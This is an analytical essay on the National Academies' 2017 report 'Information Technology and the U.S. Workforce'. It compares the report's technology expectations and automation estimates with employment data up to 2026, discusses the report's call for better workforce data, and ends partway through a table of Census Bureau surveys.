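# The National Academies' 2017 Report "Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce"

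## What the 2017 report was and why it gave no forecast of job losses

The National Academies' *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017) is a book-length study of how computing, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) were affecting work in the United States and how they might affect it next. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-chaired the 13-member committee that wrote it. The committee first met in June 2015, and the Academies announced the report in March 2017. The members named several technologies they expected to mature within ten years and asked for much better data on work, but they did not forecast how many jobs the country would lose or gain.

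### The committee and its charge

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the US government; Congress chartered the oldest of them in 1863. For a consensus study, they appoint a committee of unpaid experts, who gather evidence, deliberate in private and publish the findings on which they agree. *Our Study Process*, the National Academies' guide to the rules in force at the time, describes the safeguards. A sponsor helps to settle the questions and the budget but has no control after that. Outside experts review the draft and check that the committee has kept to its assigned task. Any committee member may publish a dissent.

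The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, sponsored the study. The committee's charge, printed as an appendix to the report, was to consider what was known and unknown about the drivers of automation, "the types and scale of jobs that might be affected", the time frame, and the consequences for society and education. The committee had to produce a research agenda and a description of useful data. It was asked to consider the scale of the effect on jobs, but not to give a number for it. The co-chairs noted in their preface that the committee was not to make specific policy recommendations.

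The committee's 13 members came from fields whose researchers rarely write together. According to the biographies in the National Academies' *Information Technology, Automation, and the U.S. Workforce*, four were economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Haltiwanger, a former chief economist of the Census Bureau. Four worked in computer science, robotics or control engineering. The other five studied people at work: a sociologist of labour, an anthropologist, a psychologist of teams, a human-factors engineer, and Stephen Barley, a scholar of organisations who had observed hospital radiology departments adopting new scanners.

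They agreed on six general findings, which the National Academies summary lists. Advances in information technology (IT) were far from over, and some of the biggest gains in AI were probably still to come. These advances would automate some jobs, augment workers in others and create new ones, and the results would depend on how people used the technology and prepared for it. Rising income inequality had several causes, including IT, globalisation and economic policy. Online platforms for on-demand work directly involved less than 1% of the workforce but could grow substantially. Workers would need more creativity, adaptability and interpersonal skill, and schools would have to adjust. Policymakers and researchers needed sustained research and better tracking of both technology and work.

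### From tasks to jobs

The National Academies committee based its second finding on the observation that most jobs consist of several tasks, and a new technology usually takes over only some of them. It gave the example of the spelling checker, which lets writers spend less time looking for misspelt words and more time on what they are writing. Their job remains, but with a different mix of activities. Knowing which tasks machines can do is therefore not enough to predict which jobs will disappear.

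Technology also creates work. The National Academies committee pointed out that when railways replaced stagecoaches, they needed managers, machinists, repairmen and conductors, and that service occupations from teaching to entertainment grew over the same period. Predictions that left out this job creation had a poor record. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected technological unemployment and a 15-hour working week. Wassily Leontief, later a Nobel laureate, compared workers to the horses of the early twentieth century and doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job, in a passage the committee dated to 1952. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner wrote in 1965 that machines were gradually making human labour redundant. The committee wrote that mass technological unemployment had not arrived, "at least so far". In a footnote, it acknowledged that Keynes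 was partly right about working hours, which had fallen a long way since the 1800s, when weeks of more than 70 hours were not uncommon.

The committee wrote that employment could fall for an extended period if machines took over a broader range of tasks at once, even though similar warnings had proved wrong for two centuries. Unemployment was below 5% in early 2016, but the share of Americans with a job was near a 20-year low. An ageing population could not fully explain this, because the share among men aged 25 to 54 had also fallen, from 95% in 1967 to 84% in 2014. The committee thought machines might have contributed.

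The report declined to predict the net employment effect (jobs created minus jobs removed, across the whole economy) mainly because job losses are easier to foresee than job gains. Anyone can look at a self-driving truck and picture the driver's task disappearing. It is much harder to picture tasks that do not exist yet, or what people will buy once something else gets cheaper. This is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of mass job loss, since the gains will look smaller than the losses when they are harder to foresee, but it does not show that the gains will be large enough to offset the losses.

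Three of the committee's cases show how differently the same process can turn out. In medical imaging, the arrival of ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) alongside the X-ray machine added occupations and removed hardly any. X-ray technicians kept much the same jobs, hospitals also hired sonographers and CT and MRI technologists, and radiologists branched into new specialities.

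University secretaries fared worse. In the 1980s they typed letters and manuscripts that professors had often drafted by hand. Once word processors arrived, professors began to type for themselves, and some now enter their own travel expenses too. Universities employ fewer administrative assistants as a result, though some of those who remain have taken on new work such as maintaining websites. Computers took over part of the secretaries' old work, but part of it moved to professors, who are better paid. A study based only on whether a computer can do a secretary's tasks would miss the work that moved to professors.

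Truck driving was the hardest case, and in 2014 it was the most common occupation in 29 states. The committee expected obstacles to full automation: lack of public trust, the cost of infrastructure, and a long period in which human and computer drivers would share the road. It thought "platooning", in which one driven truck leads a string of driverless ones, would probably come sooner. Cheaper transport might increase demand for deliveries, and so for drivers, offsetting some of the job losses. In the long run the committee still expected fewer truck drivers, and it thought any new jobs would require skills that most current drivers lacked.

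### How large would the offset have to be?

The committee gave no figures for that offset, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose partial automation cuts the driver labour needed per delivery by 20% and the price of a delivery by 10%. The price falls by less than the labour because hauliers also pay for fuel, vehicles and the new equipment. The effect on driver employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a price change. With a constant elasticity ε, the number of deliveries is multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.9^ε, and driver employment by 0.8 ÷ 0.9^ε.

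| Elasticity of demand | Change in deliveries | Change in driver employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5% | −16% |
| 1 | +11% | −11% |
| 2 | +23% | −1% |
| 2.1 | +25% | about 0 |
| 3 | +37% | +10% |

At an elasticity of 1, demand rises in proportion to the fall in price, and about one driver in nine still loses work. Employment holds steady only at an elasticity of about 2.1. The same truck can therefore raise or lower the number of drivers, depending on how strongly customers respond to price, which engineers cannot measure in a laboratory. If weak competition lets hauliers keep half of the saving and cut the price by only 5%, the break-even elasticity roughly doubles, to about 4.4.

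Even this determines only the number of drivers. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend exactly as much on delivery as before, so money that used to pay drivers now pays for something else, perhaps software, maintenance or profit. The net effect on jobs in the country also depends on how many jobs that money supports, and where.

The committee also put great weight on human decisions. When machine tools first became programmable, managers gave the programming to specialists and left machinists to watch the machines run. Once computers were small enough to build into the tools, machinists learned to revise the code, and programming became part of their trade. Similarly, executives chose to send clerical and engineering work abroad; e-mail and teleconferencing did not require it. On this view, nobody can tell from the technology alone whether it will raise or lower employment, because the effect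 depends partly on choices that employers and governments have yet to make.

### The studies that put a number on automation

Other researchers had published numerical estimates, and the National Academies committee reviewed three of them. The best known was by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford in 2013. They used their own judgment to label 70 occupations, giving each a 1 if a state-of-the-art computer with enough data could do all of its tasks and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a machine-learning program on those labels and used it to estimate the probability that each of about 700 occupations could be automated. The occupations came from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks and skills they involve. About 47% of US jobs were in occupations with a probability of 70% or more of being automatable over the next few decades.

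In 2014, Stuart Elliott compared accomplishments reported in a decade of articles from two AI and robotics magazines with the ability levels that O*NET assigns to jobs. In his preliminary results, leading systems matched the level needed for about 81% of current jobs. In 2015, the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, examined 2,000 work activities and judged that existing technology could automate 45% of them. The share would rise to 58% if computers could handle language as well as the median person. But the institute found that only 5% of jobs could be automated completely.

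The three automation estimates of 5%, 47% and 81% differ largely because each team counted something different: whole jobs with current technology, whole jobs over decades, or general levels of ability. All three estimated what was technically feasible. The committee called such work provocative and systematic, but listed factors the work left out, including cost, the difficulty of combining components into a working system, market demand and public acceptance. It asked for ways to test the accuracy of such predictions and did not adopt any of the figures.

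The 2017 report did not discuss the sharpest reply to Frey and Osborne, a 2016 working paper that Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation alike. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn instead used a survey in which individual workers reported what they did. Many people in occupations rated as high-risk spent time on things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with other people. Accounting for these differences removed most of the apparent risk. With the same 70% threshold, the share of US jobs at high risk fell to 9%. A 2018 OECD study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini put the share at 14% across 32 countries.

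The co-chairs' later work also supports the focus on tasks. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What can machines learn, and what does it mean for occupations*, scored 18,156 O*NET tasks for their suitability for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve through experience. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few were fully automatable. According to slides the National Academies later posted about the 2017 report, these scores had no correlation with wages. This is hard to reconcile with a chart the committee had reproduced from the White House's economic advisers, who used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to conclude that low-paid jobs were the most exposed. So the analysis behind the 47% figure was weak evidence of which workers were at risk, as well as of how many. The figure has not exactly been refuted, and employment statistics alone cannot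 confirm it, because it described what could feasibly be automated over a few decades, not actual job losses.

### Slow productivity and unequal incomes

Official US figures showed that growth in productivity, the ratio of output to input, sped up in the mid-1990s and then slowed in the decade before the report. The slowdown began before the 2008 recession. It was also a puzzle for anyone who thought machines were already replacing people on a large scale, because that should make productivity grow quickly.

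The National Academies committee weighed several explanations for the productivity slowdown. One was that statistics miss some gains. If a free mapping app replaces a navigation device that people used to buy, they are better off, but measured output may fall. The committee accepted this point but cited research that mismeasurement could account for only a small fraction of the slowdown. Another explanation was that new technology takes time to raise productivity. Large business software systems had taken up to seven years to deliver their full benefits because firms had to reorganise around them, and the redesign and training could be worth ten times as much as the hardware. Factories that adopted electricity gained a little at first and much more decades later, after their owners had rearranged production. Robert Gordon argued that recent inventions were less valuable than earlier ones,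 and Lawrence Summers argued that persistently weak demand was holding the economy back. The committee also cited evidence of a widening gap between the most and least productive firms, which could mean that new methods were spreading more slowly.

The committee did not settle on one explanation for the weak productivity figures, though it leaned towards a delay before new technology raises productivity. It judged the figures "not necessarily inconsistent" with rapid technical change. That is plausible, and the history of electricity supports it. It is also convenient, because a long and variable lag can be used to explain away almost any run of disappointing figures. The committee allowed that the lag might last decades, so its account gave little guidance on when to expect an effect on jobs.

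The committee wrote that there was a debate "among committee members" over how much of the rise in inequality to attribute to technology. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of income going to the top 1% of households rose from about 10% to over 20%. Technology could have contributed by raising the demand for educated workers relative to others, by shifting income from labour to the owners of capital, or by letting the most successful performers and firms sell to the whole world. But over the same years unions weakened, the real minimum wage fell, trade grew and tax rates changed. The committee ended the chapter by stating that the forces behind employment and wage inequality are not "exclusively or even primarily technological".

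The co-chairs made a stronger claim in their own commentary for *Nature* that April, which Scientific American reprinted as *We Must Track How Technology Is Changing Work*. They wrote that technology was not the only reason gains were concentrated at the top, "but it is probably the most important one". The difference between the two statements suggests how much less definite the report became because 13 people had to agree on it.

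### Was the caution justified?

Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reviewed the report in May 2017 on the blog Conversable Economist. Taylor called it a nice overview and said it emphasised summarising views and linking to research, "rather than on trying to draw hard bottom lines". Taylor was describing the report more than complaining about it, but the same observation can be made as a complaint. The National Academies committee's charge had mentioned the scale of the jobs affected and the time frame. In the introduction, the committee listed how many jobs automation was eliminating and how many it was creating among the questions it would begin to address, but the report gives no such count.

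Mitchell defended the lack of a job-loss count by saying that one was impossible. He told Spice, in *Policymakers “Flying Blind” Into Future of Work*, a Carnegie Mellon news article, that "nobody can judge today the relative impacts of these different forces" or their net outcome. He told Route Fifty's *Agencies ‘flying blind’ without more data* (2017) that his biggest surprise in two years of work had been how little the government could see of what was going on. Because no agency was measuring the trend in automation, the committee could hardly project it.

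Poor data are a better reason for not giving a single number than for not giving a range, since a forecast can be widened to allow for them. The committee seems to have accepted this for technology, because the National Academies research agenda proposes a standing panel of experts to forecast technical progress and its impacts, and methods for predicting progress at stated levels of confidence. The members could have tried this on employment, with separate estimates for different policies, and published the range of their own answers. Given how much they disagreed about the past, the range might have been too wide to be useful, but it would at least have shown readers how far apart their estimates were.

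The report did, however, contain some firm conclusions about work. The National Academies committee expected shifts within and between occupations to matter much more than changes in the total number of jobs, though it would not say whether that total would rise or fall. It expected automation to eventually reduce the demand for truck drivers, and computers to keep widening income gaps as long as they replaced low-wage and middle-wage tasks. It also said that some kinds of work would remain open only to humans "for the foreseeable future, if not forever", a far bolder claim than any it made about total employment.

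## The technologies it expected within ten years, and what arrived

The National Academies committee was more willing to forecast technology than employment. It looked at what already worked in laboratories and leading firms, and assumed that much of it would spread. New technology often spreads slowly. Computers could find faces in photographs in the 1990s, but camera makers had used the technique widely for only about five years when the committee wrote. An early product could therefore show what ordinary firms might be using a decade later. The committee expected progress to continue at the same pace or speed up, because algorithms and hardware were improving, online data were accumulating and companies were spending more on AI research.

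The method suits technologies that already exist in some form. It cannot predict inventions, and it is little help in estimating how long a prototype will take to become cheap and reliable.

### The ten-year list

The committee named six areas where it thought advances were likely over the coming decade, and three further advances it considered less likely but far-reaching. Its confidence varied by item. It expected self-driving vehicles to mature, but said only that automated sewing "could" follow from progress in handling soft materials. The committee was inconsistent about translation. It wrote in the technology chapter that computers "might" reach reliable real-time translation by telephone, but in the summary that such translation "will probably" reach routine use in telephones and earpieces. The decade ends in March 2027, a few months from now.

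| Development | Committee's expectation in 2017 | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | "will mature and become more widespread" | In service in several US cities; Waymo passed 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in April 2025 |
| Flexible assembly lines | Further progress "expected", including in low-volume manufacturing | Factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, against about 230,000 in 2014 |
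| Sewing and soft materials | "could lead to increased automation" of clothing, leather goods and furniture | Sewing is still mostly manual |
| Machine vision and hearing | "likely" to advance, probably beyond human ability | Better than people on many narrow tests; US regulators had authorised over 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, most of them for imaging |
| Real-time translation | "might" (chapter) or "will probably" (summary) | On sale; Apple added live translation to its earphones in September 2025 |
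| Text reading | Gap with human readers "likely to narrow" | Narrowed greatly; Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in some 700,000 words at once in February 2024 |
| Routine office work | Partial automation "may reduce the need for clerical staff" | Anthropic (October 2024) and OpenAI (January 2025) released AI agents that operate ordinary office software |
| Learning from data while guaranteeing privacy | Less likely | Possible, but at a cost in quality |
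| Computers that ordinary users can instruct | Less likely; "truly dramatic" if achieved | Arrived; people describe a program in plain language and AI writes it |
| Human-level reading | Less likely; also "dramatic" | Largely arrived, though models still make mistakes |

Driverless cars arrived roughly on the industry's schedule but have spread slowly. The committee reported industry predictions of first-generation driverless cars by 2020 and a driverless service by 2030. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Five years later it had only about 2,500 cars. Trucks are further behind. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, then put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. The committee also counted Tesla's "self-driving mode" as an early commercial example, but that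 system needed an attentive driver, so the technology was less mature in 2017 than the wording implied.

Factory robots spread mostly outside the United States. American firms installed about 34,000 in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry body whose figures the committee used. The committee had reported nearly 32,000 for 2014. Over the same period, China's share of world installations rose from about a quarter to more than half. In soft-materials manufacturing, Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and Atlanta but had closed both by 2020. The committee was right to expect at most a "minimal" return of such industries to rich countries.

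Several of the companies the committee cited as examples failed to benefit from the trends they illustrated. Uber was testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh but sold that business in 2020. The meeting-scheduling start-up x.ai closed in 2021. The committee thought systems like IBM's Watson might have "game-changing consequences" for medicine, but IBM agreed to sell its Watson health business in 2022.

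### Why the less likely items did well

Two of the three less likely developments, human-level reading and computers that ordinary users can instruct, have advanced further than automated sewing, which was on the main list. The committee had given part of the reason when it noted that the horseless carriage spread slowly because factories had to build each one, while people worldwide can download software.

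Research on letting ordinary users instruct computers was also further along than its place on the list suggests. In 2016, Mitchell and two colleagues had published work on a personal assistant that users could teach new commands in ordinary language. The committee thought such systems could increase the number of effective programmers from a few to billions. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the name "vibe coding" to the then-common practice of describing what a program should do and accepting much of the code without reading it.

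Privacy-preserving learning has been the slowest of the three to develop. The usual method, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals almost nothing about any single record. Google used it to train the language model VaultGemma in 2025 and judged the result comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The committee had thought a solution would greatly increase the number of AI products, especially in medicine. Developers made rapid progress without one by training on vast amounts of text from the open web.

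The breakthrough behind these language models came just after the report, in June 2017, when Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, a neural network design that relates every word in a passage to the others and can train efficiently on large amounts of text. Nearly all large language models are based on it. The committee could not have found this design among existing prototypes, but it had warned that an unexpected advance in AI algorithms might allow "the straightforward automation of a type of knowledge work". It added that firms would need time to turn such an advance into usable software and fit it into their operations. OpenAI released ChatGPT five and a half years after the transformer paper.

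The committee's warning about knowledge work was a good one, but the committee did not estimate its probability or say which kind of knowledge work was most at risk, so a school or employer could not have done much with it in 2017.

### What happened to the jobs

The main source on the technologies' effect on employment is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts jobs. Its large annual survey of employers leaves out the self-employed, as the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains.

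| Occupation | Around the time of the report | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,704,520 (May 2016) | 2,070,480 (May 2024) | +21% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | about 280,000 (2016) | 392,880 (May 2025) | about +40% |
| Interpreters and translators, including self-employed | 68,200 (2016) | 75,300 (2024) | +10% |
| Office and administrative support, adjusted | about 20 million (May 2016) | 17,753,430 (May 2025) | about −11% |
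| Radiologists | no separate count | 26,770 (May 2025) | unknown |

Truck drivers are the clearest case of a technology advancing while the occupation it threatens grows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.70 million drivers of heavy trucks in May 2016 and 1.80 million in May 2020. *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers salary*, a page on bls-wages.pages.dev that republishes the Bureau's data, gives 2.07 million for May 2024. Part of the increase may come from a change of definition, since the later counts explicitly include tow-truck drivers. The Bureau's own *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projected growth of 4% between 2022 and 2032. Anyone who avoided the trade in 2017 for fear of driverless trucks did so too early, but these figures don't contradict the committee, which expected automation to "ultimately" reduce the need for drivers and gave no date.

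The employer survey cannot settle the question for taxi drivers because it leaves out independent contractors, including most people who drive for ride-hailing apps. A fall in the number of employed taxi drivers could simply mean that passengers had switched to Uber, which also uses human drivers.

There is no exact baseline for radiologists either, because the Bureau counted them with other physicians in 2016. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists. The National Academies committee wrote only that better machine vision "could affect" their jobs. Deena Mousa, in *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2025), reported that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. So hospitals wanted more radiologists even though they could buy hundreds of approved programs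 for reading scans.

The number of paralegals also grew. The count of 392,880 comes from Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*, another site that republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. A separate household survey suggests that growth has since stopped. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 388,000 full-time paralegals in 2022 and 378,000 in 2025, a small difference for a survey of this kind. The Bureau expects little or no change between 2024 and 2034.

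Translators are another useful test because the committee was fairly confident about the technology but did not discuss the occupation. The trade publication Slator reported that the Bureau counted 68,200 interpreters and translators in 2016 and expected 80,300 by 2026. Slator later reported that the Bureau's estimate for 2023 was about 78,300, nearly a third of them self-employed. A careers-site profile, *Interpreters and Translators*, gives 75,300 for 2024. If the two latest figures are comparable, the occupation lost about 4% of its jobs in a year.

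Pay is a stronger sign of pressure on translators. Their median wage rose 16.1% between May 2019 and May 2025, according to Wagedex's calculations from the Bureau's data, while the median occupation's rose 24.5%. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so a typical translator's pay bought less in 2025 than in 2019. These figures probably understate the pressure because they leave out freelancers, whose clients can switch to machine translation without dismissing anyone.

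Clerical work is the only large group on the list that clearly shrank. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that office and administrative support fell from about 20 million people in May 2016 to 17.75 million in May 2025, while total employment in the survey grew by about 11%. The published 2016 figure was about 22 million, but it included about 2 million stock clerks whom the government later reclassified as warehouse and transport workers. The decline fits the committee's statement that partial automation might reduce the need for clerical staff even if no job disappeared completely. It began long before language models, so older software and online self-service must account for much of it.

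### Creativity, persuasion and the advice on skills

The National Academies committee wrote that computers were still "far from" showing creativity or intuition, persuading people, solving problems with imagination or leading a team. This was accurate in 2017, but it was weaker support for the committee's claim that some work might always be done by people. The committee also gave a reason to doubt that claim. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had used driving as an example of a skill that people cannot fully put into words, and engineers were already teaching machines to drive.

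AI is now as persuasive as people, and in some settings more so. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But debating and canvassing are short encounters, and much of the persuasion people do at work, such as managing staff or negotiating with a long-standing client, depends on trust built over years.

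The evidence on imaginative problem solving is even harder to reconcile with the committee's view. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He found it with Claude, the company's AI, and guided the approach until near the end. That month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

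Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check each step of a proof. Few managers or designers get such quick and certain feedback. The program that beat a Go champion had a similar advantage. The National Academies committee noted that it had learned by playing millions of games against versions of itself, and that this method works only where a computer can simulate the problem almost perfectly.

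Software lies between the two. A computer can test whether a program runs, but not whether anyone wants it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). People still seem to do much of the deciding, checking and coordinating needed to turn code into a product.

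The committee based its advice to develop creativity, adaptability and interpersonal skill partly on the claim about computers' limits. The case for creativity has weakened most, at least where it assumed that machines could not produce original work. The co-chairs' later research is consistent with this. Multimedia artists and animators are among the 15 most suitable occupations in the ranking by suitability for machine learning reproduced in the National Academies slides. Massage therapists have the lowest score, and stonemasons and plasterers are also near the bottom. The committee had mentioned dexterity outside routine tasks as a human strength but left it out of its main advice.

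A second reason to value interpersonal skill does not depend on what machines can do. The National Academies research agenda noted that customers and workers sometimes prefer to deal with a person. In an experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, published in 2024, people who described a personal situation felt more heard after reading AI-written replies than human ones, but they felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI. On this evidence, a person can remain more valuable than a machine that writes better. But the preference protects jobs only if customers will pay to deal with a person, and people who once valued a bank teller's greeting got used to cash machines.

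Adaptability is the safest and vaguest of the three recommendations. The National Academies committee warned that emphasising "any fixed set of skills might be too backward-looking", and thought schools did too little to teach flexibility. That warning has held up better than the committee's own list of lasting human abilities, but it is little help to a student deciding what to study first.

### From low-paid to well-paid work

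A White House analysis of Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities led the National Academies committee to expect more automation of low-wage jobs. The median probability was 83% for occupations paying less than $20 an hour, 31% for those paying $20 to $40, and 4% for those paying more.

Research on language models has found nearly the opposite pattern. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time needed to do it without reducing quality. It estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that higher-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, examined what people used Claude for. Use was highest in fairly well-paid occupations such as programming, and lower in both the worst-paid and the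 best-paid.

The reversal comes partly from the technology, which handles text and code much better than physical tasks such as mopping, and partly from how researchers framed the question. Frey and Osborne treated creative and social intelligence as obstacles to automation, so well-paid professions that rely on them were bound to look safe. They also estimated the probability that whole occupations could be automated, whereas Eloundou and colleagues asked only whether a model could save time on a task. A lawyer who can draft contracts twice as fast with a model is highly exposed by the second measure, but may earn more as a result.

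Exposure has therefore shifted toward higher-paid jobs, but job losses among the occupations the committee named have not. Clerical workers, the one group with a clear decline, earned an average of $51,560 in May 2025, compared with $69,770 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Radiologists averaged $381,530.

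## Its call for better data, and what has been built since

The committee's most detailed requests were for better data. In 2017 the US government tracked jobs and wages closely but collected little data on the technology workers used. *Data Sources and Methods* (2017), the report's chapter on measurement, described the main sources. Every month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected employment, hours and pay from about 300,000 workplaces, and Census Bureau interviewers asked about 60,000 households who was working and in what job. Neither survey covered whether an employer had installed new software or robots. O*NET, the government's database of occupations, covered about 1,000 of them, but the government had changed its questionnaire and codes too often to allow comparisons between years.

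The law made the gap worse because the Census Bureau could use business tax records but could not share them with the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product.

On-demand work was especially hard to measure. The government had last surveyed temporary and contract workers in 2005, before Uber existed. The household survey showed no rise in self-employment or second jobs, so either the gig economy was small or people were describing their work in unexpected ways. The committee cited research that gave reason to suspect the latter. Katharine Abraham, committee member John Haltiwanger and two colleagues had matched survey answers to administrative data and found that many people who called themselves employees were recorded as independent contractors.

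### Why a fall in clerical jobs is hard to explain

Suppose a firm with 40 clerks buys invoicing software and has 30 clerks two years later. Its payroll count would be the same whether the software caused the drop, the firm lost customers, or it sent its invoices to an outside contractor.

To separate them, a researcher needs to know when the firm adopted the software and what happened at similar firms that did not. If those firms cut their clerks by 15%, this one would probably have lost six anyway, and the software accounts for about four of the ten. With linked worker histories, the researcher could then see whether the clerks changed jobs within the firm, found work elsewhere or stopped earning. The comparison between firms can still mislead, because firms that buy software may already have been growing or shrinking faster than others.

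In *Workforce Automation* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, still found no comprehensive data on which firms used advanced technologies. Federal layoff data also didn't include the reasons for layoffs. GAO instead used Frey and Osborne's list of high-risk occupations and found no meaningfully higher rate of job loss in them. Automation might have eliminated few jobs by then, or the list might have been wrong.

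Researchers who instead used data on industrial robot sales got conflicting results, which GAO summarised. Daron Acemoglu, another committee member, and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional robot reduced employment in the surrounding area by about six workers. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found no significant effect on total hours worked across 17 developed countries. The two teams studied different places with different methods. The sales figures did not identify the firms that bought the robots, so nobody could check either result against what happened inside those firms.

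### What the committee proposed

The National Academies' *Findings and a Path Forward* (2017), the chapter with the research agenda, proposed three indexes. A technology progress index would combine measures such as computing power, storage costs, internet coverage and scores on standard tests of speech recognition. An AI progress index would cover abilities such as driving, medical diagnosis, legal advice and robotic dexterity. A diffusion index would track how quickly firms take up new technology, using adoption rates, the time from invention to use, and the productivity gap between leading firms and the median firm.

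The committee modeled the first index on the Consumer Price Index, in which statisticians weight each price by its share of household spending. Technology has no such obvious weights. Suppose an index covers only translation and manual dexterity, and translation scores double while dexterity scores stay the same. With equal weights, the index rises from 100 to 150. If the weights are instead each skill's share of wages, say 2% for translation and 98% for dexterity, it rises to 102. The committee left such choices to later research.

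Tests also become too easy as programs improve. The committee suggested ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs, but its organisers held their last annual contest in 2017 because the best programs were making so few errors. An index based on it would have levelled off while machine vision kept improving. The diffusion index was the most useful of the three for questions about jobs, since a technology can replace or help workers only once employers use it.

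The committee modelled its proposed standing panel of forecasters on the groups of economists who regularly predict growth. It admitted that expert forecasts "generally have a poor record" but thought better methods could help. One advantage of a permanent panel is that anyone can check how accurate its past predictions were. No federal agency set one up. The nearest equivalent is a private panel of more than 300 experts who regularly answer questions about AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025.

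To track the workforce, the National Academies committee proposed adding questions to existing federal surveys, because only large surveys repeated at regular intervals can follow a trend. It also proposed data centres where researchers could combine government statistics with records from companies such as LinkedIn and the payroll processor ADP, with universities acting as brokers between government and the companies. Company records are timely and detailed, but they cover only a company's own users or clients. The committee's favourite example of private data, the Billion Prices Project, collected online prices for about 15 million products and calculated inflation daily, but it could not easily cover services, so the committee treated it as a complement to official statistics.

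Fieldwork was meant to establish causes. A researcher who spends months in a workplace can see who takes over a task when a machine arrives. GAO did briefer fieldwork at 16 firms. Officials at a medical centre said that robots carrying linen and waste had eliminated 17 positions, but the centre had moved the workers to other jobs, so a count of layoffs would have missed the change. An appliance maker used new technology to produce parts it had previously bought, and hired more production workers. GAO had picked firms that already reported effects on their workforce, so its cases can be used to study how such changes happen but not to estimate how common they are.

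### Who took up the request

Mitchell and Brynjolfsson focused on data in their *Nature* commentary, *Track how technology is transforming work*. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Report Details the Impact of IT on the U.S. Workforce* quotes their warning that "policymakers are flying blind" and that the lack of information could at worst be disastrous. They proposed an integrated strategy for combining public and private data. The phrase "flying blind" made headlines, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted the warning at length in a cover story.

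The GAO study, requested by two members of the House of Representatives, is the clearest case of official use. GAO staff used the committee's list of technologies, described the three indexes and recommended that the Department of Labor find ways to track how technology affects workers.

The Senate Appropriations Committee had already told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to report on a data strategy, in instructions accompanying the 2019 budget. In the passage, which the Bureau reproduced in its progress report for fiscal year 2020, the committee complains of "insufficient data" but does not mention the National Academies, so the senators may have reached the same view independently.

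The Bureau of Labor Statistics hired the polling company Gallup to find the gaps. Gallup reviewed the statistical agencies of all 36 countries then in the OECD and reported in *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market* that none had a comprehensive approach. The bureau collected nothing that directly measured the spread of technology. In June 2020, it asked six experts, including Mitchell and Acemoglu, to review Gallup's work. Their suggestions included adding questions about tasks and technology to a household survey and questions about technology to a survey of employers.

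GAO now lists its recommendation as implemented. According to GAO's page on the study, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published Gallup's report, held the expert conference, formed working groups and began issuing its employment projections every year. The Department of Labor also studied whether O*NET could track changes in occupations. These steps were mostly preparations, and none of them carried out GAO's first suggestion, which was to ask workers or firms whether technology had led to job losses, shorter hours or different tasks.

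### What the Census Bureau now asks firms

The Census Bureau has done more than any other agency to fill the gap.

| Survey | First asked | Approximate sample | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey | 2018 | 850,000 firms | Use of ten technologies, including machine learning and robotics |
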